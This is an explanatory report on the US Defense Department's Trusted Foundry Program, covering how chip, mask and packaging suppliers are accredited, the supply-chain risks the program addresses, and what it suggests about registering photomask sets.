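# The US Trusted Foundry Program: how mask and chip suppliers are accredited, and what it shows about registering masks

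## What masks do and where a military chip can be compromised

The Trusted Foundry Program is how the US Department of Defense (DoD), which now calls itself the Department of War, obtains custom chips from companies whose sites, staff and procedures it has checked. The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a DoD body in Sacramento, California, accredits the companies and manages the program. The Trusted Access Program Office (TAPO), which began inside the National Security Agency (NSA) and now belongs to DMEA, arranges contracts with foundries, the plants that make chips to other organisations' designs. The program started in 2004 with IBM as its only foundry, but its name is now misleading because it covers more than foundries. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the agency's own description of the scheme, lists chip design, mask manufacturing, packaging and testing among the services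 it accredits.

The program mainly concerns application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one particular use, such as processing the signals of one type of radar. Manufacturers sell off-the-shelf chips, such as memories and general processors, to anyone. A saboteur would find it easier to single out a custom chip with a military customer than to work out which of a memory plant's products will end up in a missile. Glum (2024) argues in *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* that hostile suppliers have most reason to tamper with chips that only the military uses. Off-the-shelf parts are also at risk. The National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019) counts programmable chips, processors and flash memories among the obvious targets in Air Force weapons.

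### From layout to finished chip

Chip companies once did nearly every step of production themselves. The Defense Science Board's *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report by outside advisers to the DoD, describes how the companies handed these steps to specialists. Materials and production equipment went first, then mask making, and by the early 2000s fabrication, assembly and testing were following. A custom chip now passes through several firms, and most handovers give new people access to the design or to something from which a skilled engineer could recover it.

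To design an ASIC for a radar, engineers at a defence contractor, or at a design house it hires, write a description of what the circuit must do. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of every feature on every layer of the chip. The layout leaves the design house as a file, usually in a format called GDSII or GDS. The industry calls this handover the tapeout because it once involved a large tape, as the First Circuit's *Errata Sheet* to a 2025 ruling on chip theft explains.

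In mask data preparation, engineers at the foundry or the mask shop convert the layout into files that the mask-writing machine can use. At finer dimensions they also distort the shapes slightly, a technique called optical proximity correction, so that the pattern prints correctly on the wafer despite the limits of the light. The pattern on a mask can therefore differ slightly from the one the designer drew.

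A photomask, or mask, is a quartz or glass plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. Photronics' *Form 10-K* for the year to October 2025 describes how the company, a leading mask maker, produces masks. An electron beam or a laser writes the pattern onto a coated blank. Technicians develop and etch the plate, inspect it against the customer's design data, repair any defects, clean it and, where necessary, cover it with a protective membrane called a pellicle. The plates ship as a set, with a different pattern for each layer. Customers sometimes want the first few within 24 hours of sending the data, and much of the company's business ships within three weeks. Photronics is an independent, or merchant, mask maker with about 636 customers. Some chip manufacturers run their own mask shops, known as captive shops.

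At the foundry, a machine projects the pattern of the first mask onto a wafer, a thin slice of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Further processing turns the pattern into a physical layer, and the foundry repeats these steps with each mask until the wafer holds many copies of the finished circuit. The masks can then stay at the foundry, even though the customer owns the design. UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, obtains masks from outside suppliers and stores them itself, according to its *Mask Service* page.

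A packaging company cuts the wafer into separate chips and gives each one a case with electrical contacts. A test house checks that the chips work, and the contractor then mounts them in the radar. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) notes that packaging and testing often take place offshore. The DoD may be unable to see any of this work. Glum reports that parts and manufacturing steps can lie five to twenty supplier tiers below the main contractor.

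### The mask set as a control point

A foundry needs a mask set to pattern wafers in volume. Electron-beam machines can draw a circuit directly onto a wafer, which is useful for prototypes, but they draw it piece by piece and are far too slow for mass production. Knowing where the mask sets are is therefore enough to tell roughly which chips a factory can make in volume.

Mask sets are also too expensive to order casually. Foundries name each generation of their process, called a node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. In lecture slides for a University of California, Davis course, Baas gives 2016 figures from the chip company AMD of about $2 million for a set at 28 nanometres, $4 million at 14 or 16, and $8 million to $10 million at 7. The cost rises partly because the features are finer and partly because sets contain more masks, since the most detailed layers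 need more than one each.

The plates are also a physical record of the design. An inspector with the right equipment can compare a mask with the design file it is supposed to match, and mask shops already do this as ordinary quality control. The basic check needed for a mask register therefore already exists. Such a register would list every mask set made, the design it carries and where it is, and would be open to an inspecting body. However, the mask shops' check only catches a plate that differs from the file. If someone altered the file before it reached the mask shop, a plate made from it will pass.

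A mask set also carries no record of how many wafers a foundry has printed with it, and the foundry can use the same masks to print chips the customer didn't order. One set can contain several designs, because customers in a multi-project wafer run share a wafer and its masks to divide the cost. A register that covered only merchant mask makers would miss the captive shops, whose market share has risen and fallen over the years, according to Photronics.

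### Theft, alteration, extra chips and a lost supplier

Writers on the program usually say a military buyer has three aims, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. In Glum's version, confidentiality means rivals and adversaries cannot learn about a system from the design of its chips or from which chips it uses. Integrity means a chip does what its designers intended and has no hidden functions, such as a kill switch or a back door. Availability, which he calls accessibility, means the DoD can get working chips when it needs them, including in a war that requires many weapons quickly.

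A criminal case shows how confidentiality can fail. Haoyang Yu designed chips at Analog Devices, a Massachusetts company, from 2014 to 2017. According to Casemine's *United States v. Yu*, a commentary on his appeal, he copied the layout file for a prototype amplifier chip, a type with infrastructure and military uses, and renamed it "Kids8600.jpg" to disguise it. He then started a rival business and sent layout files to Win Semiconductor, the Taiwanese foundry for which Analog Devices was adapting its own designs. In 2022, a jury convicted him of possessing the stolen layout and cleared him of other charges, including illegal export. An appeals court upheld the conviction in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microchip Engineer’s Trade Secrets Conviction Upheld on Appeal* (2025).

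The file was worth stealing because recovering the layout from a finished chip is slow. Witnesses at the trial said it would take several weeks to a month, before any prototypes were made. A foundry doesn't have to recover the layout because it receives it in the normal course of business. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) points out that foundry staff can extract the circuit's full wiring directly from the GDSII file.

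Yu's business is also an example of chips being made without permission. The Department of Justice's *Former Engineer Sentenced for Possessing Stolen Semiconductor Trade Secret* (2023) puts his output at about 10,000 chips built with stolen Analog Devices property, some of which were on sale before Analog Devices released its own version. That figure comes from prosecutors, and the jury did not accept their whole case, but it gives an idea of how easily someone with a layout file can get chips produced. Yu's business seemed to the foundry to be an ordinary customer, and it asked the foundry to treat the files as proprietary.

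Engineers worry more about a version of this in which the foundry itself is responsible. For example, a contractor orders 25 wafers, but the foundry makes 30 with the same masks, and the chips from the extra five go to the grey market. The trade calls this overbuilding. It breaches confidentiality because the foundry has used the design beyond what its owner allowed. It can also damage integrity, because the surplus chips may reach buyers as genuine parts without full testing. There appears to be no public record of a foundry doing this with a military chip.

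Much the same is true of alteration, the threat to integrity that most shaped the program. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) models the typical attack, in which trusted people design and test the chip but someone at the foundry inserts a small additional circuit, called a hardware Trojan. In the radar chip, a few added gates might stay inactive through every test, then shut the processor down when a particular signal arrives. To put the Trojan in every chip of a production run, an attacker would need a changed pattern on at least one mask, which is another reason to keep track of masks.

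There is little evidence that anyone has compromised a chip in a US weapon. Cohen (2007) testified that studies by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the DoD, had found "plausible instances" where threats to chip integrity were real, but could not give details in public. Glum, who wants the program expanded, writes that no known malicious part has come from a DMEA-accredited supplier in more than 15 years. But the Defense Science Board held in 2005 that neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering could be relied on to find unwanted changes in a finished chip. If that is right, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. The board concluded that trust cannot be added after fabrication, and the program follows that reasoning by checking the people and places that make a chip instead of relying on inspection of the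 finished chip.

The lost supplier is IBM, which had been the DoD's only source of leading-edge trusted chips for over a decade when it announced in October 2014 that it would transfer its chip plants to the foreign-owned company GlobalFoundries. Mak (2015) described the case to Congress in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which found no near-term alternative. The DoD lost this supplier without anyone stealing a design or altering a circuit. Mak testified that the DoD's strategy had addressed integrity and confidentiality but not the risk of depending on one source.

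Changing foundries is hard because a layout suits one foundry's process, and the masks made from it are little use elsewhere. In the Yu case, Analog Devices needed months of expert work to move an acquired company's designs to the Taiwanese foundry, and each prototype run cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Why the DoD is a weak customer

The DoD is a small customer, so it is less able than a large one to guard against such losses by paying suppliers to stay or threatening to leave. The Defense Science Board estimated in 2005 that defence accounted for 1 or 2 per cent of the chip market, down from 7 per cent in the 1970s. It also estimated that the department was generating at least 50 to 60 new critical types of chip a year, so its small demand was spread over many designs.

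Mask costs make this worse, because a set costs the same however many chips it is used to make. At $2 million a set, the masks add 20 cents to each chip in a run of ten million, and $2,000 to each in a run of a thousand. Shared wafer runs reduce the problem but don't remove it. Glum reports that suppliers delay small DoD orders or fail to fill them. Export-control rules can also forbid a contractor from telling a supplier exactly what it needs. Some buyers respond by hiding the end use behind layers of intermediary companies, which may get the chip made but also makes it harder to trace.

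Commercial chip makers move quickly to new processes and drop old ones, while the military keeps weapons in service for decades and needs the original parts to repair them. Replacing an obsolete chip with a newer design means testing and qualifying the system again, which is too slow and costly to do for every part that goes out of production. Much of what the DoD needs is therefore old by commercial standards. Glum classes processes of 7 nanometres or less as state of the art, those of roughly 28 to 45 nanometres as established practice, and anything larger as legacy. These classifications change quickly. In 2015, Mak still described 90 nanometres as generally leading-edge.

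The industry has also moved away from the United States. Mak described chip manufacturing as largely foreign and primarily Asian, and Glum placed the most advanced plants in Taiwan and South Korea. Mask making follows a similar pattern, with six of Photronics' eleven plants in Taiwan, China and South Korea and three in the United States. IDA observed that US chip companies employ many foreign citizens and cannot easily adopt the DoD's rules for trusted work, so even a US plant may be unsuitable.

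The government tried to do without commercial suppliers when the NSA set up its own chip plant. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) dates this to the years after 1990. National Semiconductor ran the plant on secure federal property. Without commercial orders to share the expense, the plant became too expensive to upgrade and then obsolete. By the early 2000s the DoD and the NSA needed a commercial foundry that would accept small secret orders, and IBM was the only US company able to meet their needs at the leading edge.

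## 2003–2012: from one IBM contract to a rule for buying custom chips

The NSA's ageing chip plant, the Special Processing Laboratory, made both masks and wafers. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2005), part of a research funding request to Congress, puts the cost of a first upgrade at $1.7 billion. Commercial alternatives were also shrinking. A statement to the Senate in the Congressional Record (2003) warned that subsidies were drawing chip manufacturing to East Asia, and that the United States would eventually lose reliable access to high-end chips from trusted sources.

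### The Wolfowitz memo and the IBM contract

In a memo on 10 October 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy". The Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, lists what he wanted. Officials were to find plants that could qualify as trusted sources of ASICs and determine which kinds of chip each could make. They were also to find ways to buy chips in the near term that preserved competition and domestic capability, develop design and test procedures to assure chips' integrity, and keep the country's commercial chip industry healthy.

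The under secretary responsible for acquisition issued three more memos on 27 January 2004, including interim guidance on ASICs. The same office used money from Congress to start a pilot with the NSA. The NSA formed TAPO to run the pilot, and TAPO managed a sole-source (non-competitive) contract with IBM.

Writers date the program to 2003 or 2004 depending on which of these events they count. Wolfowitz's memo dates from 2003. The contract also does in a sense, because its ten one-year options ran to the end of fiscal year 2013, which puts the start of the first option at 1 October 2003, the first day of fiscal 2004. Mak, the Potomac Institute and a Defense Acquisition University page called *Trusted Foundry Program* all give 2004, the year of the guidance and of TAPO's creation. One of the January 2004 memos is titled "Expansion of the Trusted Foundry Program", so some version of the program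 probably existed by the end of 2003. However, the DoD's budget line for it shows no spending before fiscal 2005.

Under the "take or pay" contract, the government paid a fixed sum each year for a set amount of access to IBM's plants, and lost whatever it had not used by year's end. According to an NSA presentation that the Defense Science Board reprinted in 2005, the money covered production runs, licensed blocks of ready-made circuitry, and prototype runs. Each prototype run included a mask set and half a batch of wafers, made quickly. The government could trade one kind of access for another within the yearly total. IBM promised two years' notice before retiring a process, so that weapons programs could place a last order.

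The DoD was a weak customer because IBM had little commercial reason to interrupt its production for a few dozen military wafers. The contract addressed this by paying IBM the same amount whether or not the orders came. The government could leave the contract at the end of any year.

IBM's staff needed security clearances, up to Secret, only where their work required them, and a more automated plant needed fewer cleared people. Accountability controls applied to every trusted part, classified or not. The chips themselves only had to meet IBM's normal commercial standard, so the extra money paid for access and control over how IBM made them. The NSA then supplied the chips to weapons programs as government property.

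The DoD planned to spend $30 million in fiscal 2005, with the NSA matching it. Part of the money paid for secure communications equipment and changes to IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, so that it could receive a security clearance. A second plant, in East Fishkill, New York, was due to follow in fiscal 2006, but the DoD's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2008) still lists the start of that work as planned. Even so, the program delivered more than 150 different chips and over 10,000 production wafers in fiscal 2006.

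### The Defense Science Board's advice

In February 2005, when the IBM contract was still new, the Defense Science Board reported that the program was a good start and met the DoD's near-term needs, but that the department had "no overall vision of its future microelectronics components needs". Officials dealt with each supply problem as it arose. The board regarded foundry contracts as a temporary measure because they would not fund the research needed to keep the country's military lead in information technology. It counted 16 US plants that would be using the newest wafer size by the end of 2005. Most of them made only memory chips or processors, and the DoD could use at most three for trusted work.

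The board judged that design data and the data used to make masks gave a saboteur the best opportunities to add something to a circuit. It considered fabrication a less attractive point of attack, although someone at the foundry could still shorten a chip's life by changing the process slightly. Yet the board's diagram of the production chain shows the program protecting only the steps the foundry controlled, which excluded design and mask making. In practice the boundary was less clear, because the IBM contract included mask sets and the board described secure transmission of design and mask data as an integral part of the program.

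The board made nine recommendations, ranging from tighter export controls on chip-making equipment to research on tamper protection. One was that every ASIC in a mission-critical system, classified or unclassified, should come from a trusted foundry, with waivers only for compelling reasons. To enforce this, the board drafted a contract clause that would have required contractors to use a trusted foundry in the United States, keep records proving it until three years after final payment, and put the same clause in their subcontracts. The draft exempted off-the-shelf chips and purely analogue ones.

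One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented in part. He supported the trusted foundry and the call for greater chip security, but he objected to the board's broader industrial policy, under which the DoD would pay to reshape a healthy and very profitable industry. His objection did not apply to accrediting suppliers.

The DoD's most serious omission in responding to the board was its failure to secure a second source of leading-edge chips. The board had noted the risk of relying on one manufacturer and reported that officials were planning surveys to find others. Ten years later, Mak testified that IBM was still the only one, and that the DoD faced difficult decisions after the sale of IBM's plants because it had not pursued alternatives when the board first raised the risk. The DoD acted on other advice, but late. The rule that the board wanted for ASICs took until 2012. The board had also wanted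 experts to look for ways to subvert field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), standard chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, and the NSA and DMEA led a study of their vulnerabilities in 2013.

### Many suppliers, but one at the leading edge

The DoD moved sooner to bring in suppliers of older technology. Its *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) sets out a plan for DMEA and the NSA to accredit companies whose processes were "behind the leading edge". DMEA finalised the criteria that year, and the name "trusted supplier program" began to be used alongside the original. The program also expanded beyond fabrication to the other steps of production. A mask shop could now obtain its own accreditation, which partly closed the gap in the board's diagram.

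The program had good reason to include older processes. When the DoD surveyed its main contractors, early responses showed that the custom chips in aircraft such as the F-22 and the Apache, and in the M-1 tank, generally had features no smaller than 900 nanometres. This was 1980s technology, ten times coarser than the then-leading 90-nanometre process. IBM's newest lines were useful for research and new systems, but not for replacing these older parts. DMEA and the NSA also planned to acquire the details of suppliers' processes, so that someone could still make a part after its original manufacturer stopped making it.

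Unlike IBM, the new suppliers received no yearly contracts with guaranteed business, only a status they could use when bidding for government work, according to the Potomac Institute. Certifying suppliers was a small part of the program's cost, about $1.3 million of the $41.3 million in the DoD's budget line for fiscal 2007, compared with $24.3 million for chips.

Even so, the list grew. An undated Trusted Foundry Program page gives a total of 49 accredited suppliers, and by July 2014 there were 62 accredited sites, including 17 foundries, two of them IBM's. The 2014 list also includes a plant belonging to the mask maker Photronics in Allen, Texas, several government laboratories and one foundry abroad, Silanna Semiconductor in Sydney.

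It is less clear how much work these sites did. Industry officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had made minimal use of accredited suppliers other than IBM, mainly because the others lacked comparable technology. The GAO interviewed only three of the top contractors, so this evidence is limited, and it is hard to reconcile with the survey of ageing chips in fielded weapons. One possible explanation is that contractors had already bought a lifetime supply of many older chips, or were still getting them from unaccredited companies. The Department of Defense acknowledged both practices in a 2014 report.

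### From a foundry program to a strategy

In 2008 Congress set broader requirements in section 254 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2009. The DoD had to examine selected weapons programs for weaknesses in their electronics supply chains, assess methods of verifying that a chip could be trusted, and produce a single strategy for managing these risks, with policies to carry it out.

The DoD sent Congress its Trusted Systems and Networks strategy in December 2009. Until then, policy had focused mainly on where a chip was made. Under the strategy, engineers identify the functions a weapon needs to complete its mission, then trace them to particular pieces of hardware and software, a process called criticality analysis. Intelligence analysts assess the companies that supply those pieces, and the program's managers choose protections in proportion to the risk. Buying from an accredited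 supplier became one of several protections, which also include testing, secure design and control over who handles a part.

### Instruction 5200.44

The strategy became standing policy on 5 November 2012, when the Department of Defense (DoD) issued Instruction 5200.44, *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2012). The DoD has since revised the instruction, but the 2012 text set the basic rule for buying custom chips.

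The instruction covers three groups of "applicable systems". The first is national security systems, a category in federal law that includes weapons, intelligence and command systems. The second is systems in Mission Assurance Category I, the DoD's label at the time for those most vital to its operations. The third is any other information system that a military department or agency decides is critical to a military or intelligence mission.

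Within these systems, the DoD must buy "integrated circuit-related products and services" from a DMEA-accredited supplier if the design is custom, the manufacturing is custom, or the supplier has tailored the product or service "for a specific DoD military end use". The military end-use condition most naturally applies to all three cases, so the rule does not extend to a custom chip that a phone maker orders for itself. It does cover a signal-processing chip designed for a military radar, and a standard circuit that a foundry makes in a special version to withstand radiation in a DoD satellite. Because the rule includes services, it also covers the companies that design, package and test the chip or make its masks.

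The rule does not require the chip to be critical to the system. However, the instruction as a whole concerns critical components, and the Department of Defense told Congress in 2014 that the policy was about critical microcircuits. A program manager could therefore reasonably conclude that a custom chip in a minor role was exempt. The instruction names no company, so the Potomac Institute overstates the requirement when it describes the instruction as requiring the use of IBM's foundry. However, IBM's was the only accredited foundry available to a program that needed a leading-edge chip.

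Most chips fall outside the rule, since ASICs made up less than 2 per cent of the chips the DoD acquired, according to the 2014 report. For FPGAs, circuit boards and ordinary commercial parts, programs need only manage the risk under the instruction, particularly once a supplier can tell that the part is for the military. The treatment of FPGAs is the hardest to defend. Foreign plants were making them, contractors often chose them as a cheaper substitute for an ASIC, and an FPGA does much the same job as a custom chip once someone has loaded a design onto it. That design can't be read from the mask set used to make the FPGA, so a mask register would miss it too.

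### How the DoD carried it out

Each major program records its critical components and the measures protecting them in a program protection plan. The under secretary for acquisition approved 18 of these plans in fiscal 2013, the first year after the instruction, compared with five the year before. By July 2014 the Defense Intelligence Agency had also completed more than 1,678 assessments of the threat from suppliers. Officials were therefore doing the paperwork, but judging whether programs followed the rule would require knowing what share of the DoD's custom chips came from accredited suppliers, which these numbers do not include.

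Programs also had recognised ways around the requirement, so the word "shall" in the instruction was weaker in practice than it looks. Programs that predated the instruction might already depend on an ASIC from an unaccredited company, and having it remade under trusted conditions could cost too much or take too long. If a program could not arrange a trusted source, the DoD required it to choose other protections.

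### A duty on buyers

The instruction binds only the DoD's own departments, agencies and commands, which rarely buy chips themselves. The Defense Science Board pointed out in 2005 that the engineers who design a subsystem usually choose its chips, and that even the main contractor on a weapon often knows little about where the chips come from.

Each contract in the chain must therefore include the requirement. For the radar chip, the program office must write it into its contract with the main contractor, who must pass it to the company building the radar. That company must then find an accredited foundry and mask shop and order a trusted flow, the controlled procedure that accredited suppliers use for such jobs. If anyone leaves the requirement out, a supplier may handle the order as ordinary commercial work, even at an accredited site. The Department of Defense warned in 2014 that accredited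 suppliers did not necessarily provide trusted services by default, and advised programs to specify a trusted flow in their contracts. The clause the board drafted in 2005 would have made such wording compulsory at every level.

The instruction does not require foundries or mask shops to join. DMEA sets the criteria, accredits the companies that apply and reviews them every year, but the instruction gives it no authority over companies that stay out. Applicants pay for their own security and the staff who run it. A mask shop with enough commercial customers could decline, and the instruction would not then require it to record its mask sets for the DoD or admit an inspector. The DoD could only offer it business as an incentive, and it guaranteed business only to IBM.

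## How a supplier becomes accredited

Accreditation starts with a company that wants the status, because the DoD cannot make a foundry or mask shop join the program. Some companies seek it before any contract requires it. SkyWater Technology, an American foundry, obtained accreditation for its packaging plant in Florida early in a DoD project there worth up to $190 million. Defense and Munitions reports that the project did not yet call for trusted status. SkyWater's chief executive said the company's security also benefited its commercial customers.

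DMEA audits each applicant's procedures, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines the building and its security, according to *Defense Speak Interpreted*, a trade column in SMT007 Magazine that reproduces DMEA's chart of the process. DCSA, called the Defense Security Service until 2019, supervises about 13,000 contractor sites. Chip suppliers are a tiny part of its work, and most of the rules it applies to them are the general ones for anyone who handles classified information.

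### Clearing the company and its staff

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information. According to DCSA's (2023) outline of the process, a government contracting office or a contractor with its own clearance must sponsor the company, which cannot request a clearance itself. DCSA checks that the sponsor has a legitimate need and that the paperwork is complete. It looks for signs of risk, refers them to other specialists, and starts personal clearances for the company's key managers. After analysing the risks, it decides how to address them, which can involve temporary restrictions, negotiations with the company, and changes to how the company is governed and run. DCSA then decides whether the company is eligible, and continues to monitor it afterwards.

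The sponsorship requirement is an obstacle for a mask shop with only commercial customers, because the shop must first find an agency or cleared contractor willing to state that it needs the shop for classified work.

Foreign ownership is often the hardest matter to settle. Officials review foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) because a foreign parent company could demand access to designs or close a plant. A company with a foreign parent can still be accredited. BAE Systems is British, and its US business has held accreditation for sites in Virginia and New Hampshire. Such companies usually place the sensitive work in a US subsidiary, put US citizens with security clearances on its board and limit what the parent can see.

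Individual employees need clearances too. Mak testified in 2015 that accreditation included obtaining both facility and personnel clearances. For masks, the level is probably Secret. In its fiscal 2018 budget request, the Department of Defense described a plan to staff a Secret-level operation inside an existing commercial mask company. DMEA does not appear to have published which jobs in a mask shop or foundry require a clearance. That information matters a great deal to a company with many foreign engineers, because they cannot normally get a clearance.

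A plant may also need changes before it can be accredited. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010) records that in fiscal 2009 the program finished the changes needed to clear IBM's chip plant in East Fishkill and its packaging plant in Bromont, Quebec. More recently, according to Semiconductor Digest, GlobalFoundries had to have security equipment, procedures and oversight in place at its plant in Malta, New York, before DMEA accredited it. The plant had to be able to receive and protect sensitive information as well as make the chips.

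### What DMEA assesses

The main headings of DMEA's criteria are public. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (2024), a briefing for a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference, lists them as cleared facilities and staff, systems for managing quality and configuration, a chain-of-custody plan with procedures and documents, internal and external audits, and process controls.

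Some of these, such as a quality management system, are normal practice in the chip industry. A quality management system is a set of written procedures for doing the work, recording faults and correcting them. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that makes its own chips, holds certification for its chip work under ISO 9001, the international standard for such systems.

Configuration management means keeping track of versions. Suppose the contractor finds an error in one layer of its radar chip and orders a replacement mask. The foundry must be able to tell the old mask from the new one and show which wafers it printed with each. A mask register would need the same information, since replacing one mask can change the chip that a mask set produces.

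Process controls keep each manufacturing step within set limits, mainly to prevent faulty wafers. They also offer some protection against the slight process changes that the Defense Science Board feared a saboteur might make.

The custody plan is more specific to trusted work. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* (Chesebrough, 2023) describes it as documentation of how a supplier acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components.

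DMEA does not appear to have published the details behind these headings, such as how many employees must have clearances, how long a supplier must keep its records, how many past jobs the assessors examine, and which failures would make a site lose its accreditation. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the assessment is. Companies usually call the process rigorous in press releases about their new accreditations, but they benefit from that impression. Chesebrough's firm promotes the program under contract, and the NDIA briefing comes from an alliance of accredited suppliers.

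A related DoD scheme for printed circuit boards, on which chips are mounted, requires applicants to demonstrate four "trust elements" with objective evidence, according to PCB007 Magazine. DMEA may well require equally good evidence from chip suppliers. However, an international inspecting body would need criteria that every member country could read, because countries would be accepting its judgment of one another's factories.

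Accrediting suppliers is cheap compared with buying chips. The Office of the Secretary of Defense put the cost of accreditation at about $4.4 million in fiscal 2009, roughly a ninth of the program's budget line. That was more than three times the figure for fiscal 2007, when the expansion had just begun. These figures exclude the companies' own spending on security.

### Nine services

DMEA accredits a site for particular services. The agency's website names eight, and its list of suppliers adds mask data parsing as a ninth. The table gives the usual industry meaning of each service.

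| Service | What the site does |
|---|---|
| Design | Turns the buyer's requirements into a finished chip layout |
| Aggregation | Combines several designs so that they can share a wafer and a mask set |
| Broker | Takes an order and arranges the production steps with other suppliers |
| Mask data parsing | Converts the layout into files for the mask-writing machine |
| Mask manufacturing | Writes, inspects and repairs the plates |
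| Foundry | Uses the masks to make wafers |
| Post-processing | Does further work on finished wafers, such as thinning them or adding solder contacts |
| Packaging and assembly | Cuts up the wafers and puts the chips in cases |
| Test | Checks that the wafers or packaged chips work |

One site can offer several of these. In September 2023 there were 193 accredited services at 83 sites, by Chesebrough's count.

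DMEA accredits mask data parsing and mask manufacturing separately. In late 2016, IBM held the accreditation for parsing in Essex Junction, Vermont, while GlobalFoundries, which had bought IBM's plant there, held the one for making masks. A design could therefore pass between two companies before anyone made a mask. To catch changes made at this stage, a mask register would need a copy of the layout from before parsing.

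A contractor that needs the radar chip can hire an accredited broker to arrange everything, or it can make its own agreements with a design house, a mask shop, a foundry and the other suppliers. A broker is simpler because the contractor doesn't need to understand each step. If the contractor makes its own agreements, it knows who is doing the work, but it must make sure that every handover is between accredited suppliers.

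DMEA has also accredited work outside the nine services. MC Press Online's *IBM Receives Trusted Supplier Accreditation from the Department of Defense* describes an accreditation for security services that IBM provides inside another, unnamed US chip manufacturer. This suggests that a manufacturer can hire an outside company for some of the security work, which could make it easier for firms with little defence experience to join.

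### Categories 1A and 1B

Suppliers describe Category 1A as the highest level. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia receives DoD ‘trusted foundry’ accreditation* says the category requires the most stringent protection and that Sandia's accreditation covers both classified and unclassified chips. DMEA's list of suppliers also mentions a Category 1B, in a footnote about a manufacturing process available only for unclassified work. Neither the list nor the certificate discussed below mentions a Category 2 or 3.

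The "1" in 1A probably refers to Mission Assurance Category I, which covered the most vital systems in an older DoD ranking of computer and weapons systems. The Defense Acquisition University's page *Trusted IC Supplier Accreditation Program* (2011) traces accreditation to interim guidance of January 2004, which began work on a policy under which Category I systems would use only trusted foundries for their custom chips. The letter seems to indicate whether the supplier can do classified work. DMEA does not explain the labels on its website, so this reading is an inference.

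### BAE's certificate

DMEA gave a certificate, DMEA's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), to BAE Systems Electronic Systems. It has two short pages.

The certificate's first page begins with the title and the words "Category 1A". In the main text, DMEA expresses the DoD's "confidence" in BAE's ability to deliver "trusted foundry microelectronic goods and services" to US government users. The certificate is worded like a reference and, unlike a licence, does not permit BAE to do anything that other companies cannot. DMEA also states on its website that the list of suppliers gives the results of an examination and does not endorse any company.

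The word "foundry" is misleading here, because the second page does not list the site as an accredited foundry. BAE's chip plant in Nashua, New Hampshire, has a separate accreditation.

The same sentence on the first page ties Category 1A to Mission Assurance Category 1, "as defined by Instruction 8500.2". The Department of Defense has since removed Mission Assurance Category 1 from Instruction 5200.44, its rule for buying custom chips, which now refers to systems with a "high impact level" for confidentiality, integrity or availability. The accreditation category still has the same name, and Onsemi, a US chip maker, announced a new Category 1A accreditation as recently as October 2024.

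The code 1RU44 appears below the certificate's text. It is a Commercial and Government Entity (CAGE) code, which the government uses to identify a supplier at a particular location, in this case BAE's site in Manassas, Virginia. The certificate has no street address, so the code is the only thing on it that connects the accreditation to a place. The unlabelled number next to the code, 341, may be a serial number.

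The certificate took effect on 27 January 2018 and came up for renewal on 27 January 2020. If these dates are typical, an accreditation lasts two years, with DMEA's yearly reviews in between. DCSA monitors the company's clearance separately, and the supplier must also carry out internal audits. DMEA does not appear to publish the results of any of these checks.

The second page lists five services: design, aggregation, broker, packaging and assembly, and testing. Each is marked "1A", so a site could perhaps have different categories for different services. For the radar chip, BAE's Manassas staff could design the circuit, arrange for other companies to make it, then package and test it. They would still need an accredited mask shop and foundry.

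Neither page mentions particular chips, mask sets or orders. DMEA has accredited BAE's way of working and relies on BAE to follow it for each job. A mask register would also need an entry for every mask set.

### How to read the list of suppliers

DMEA accredits particular sites for particular services, so a company's name on its list can mislead. Global Military Communications' *US Department of Defense expands Mercury Systems Trusted Supplier accreditation* (2017) reports that Mercury, which makes military electronics, was accredited for design at its site in Chelmsford, Massachusetts, and as a broker and for packaging, assembly and test at its site in Phoenix, Arizona. A contractor could not send packaging work to Chelmsford and call it trusted, even though Mercury was accredited for packaging in Phoenix.

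Accreditation can even be limited to a single manufacturing process. Sandia was already accredited for design when DMEA added its foundry in Albuquerque, New Mexico, for one radiation-hardened process with 350-nanometre features. DMEA's list has included a table of the processes each foundry offers, which a buyer can use to check whether a supplier's trusted process is the one the design needs.

Even at the right site, the buyer must explicitly ask for the trusted flow, according to a note at the top of the list. Chesebrough (2022), in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers*, advises buyers to repeat the request at each stage. GlobalFoundries offers a commercial flow, a trusted flow and one that meets the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US export rules for military goods. A contractor might choose the ITAR flow because its chip is for a weapon and assume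 that this is enough. That flow would help it comply with export law, but the chip would not count as trusted.

This also affects how to interpret companies' claims. When DMEA accredited SkyWater's Florida plant, the company announced that all of its operations were trusted. SkyWater meant that all its sites were accredited. It also has commercial customers, and their orders do not become trusted just because an accredited site makes them.

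A commercial customer can order a mask set from an accredited shop without requesting the trusted flow, and there is then no need to record the masks under the program. Most of the masks from such a shop could therefore be outside the program. This limits the program's value as a model for registering masks, because a register meant to show which chips a factory can make would have to include the commercial work that the DoD leaves alone.

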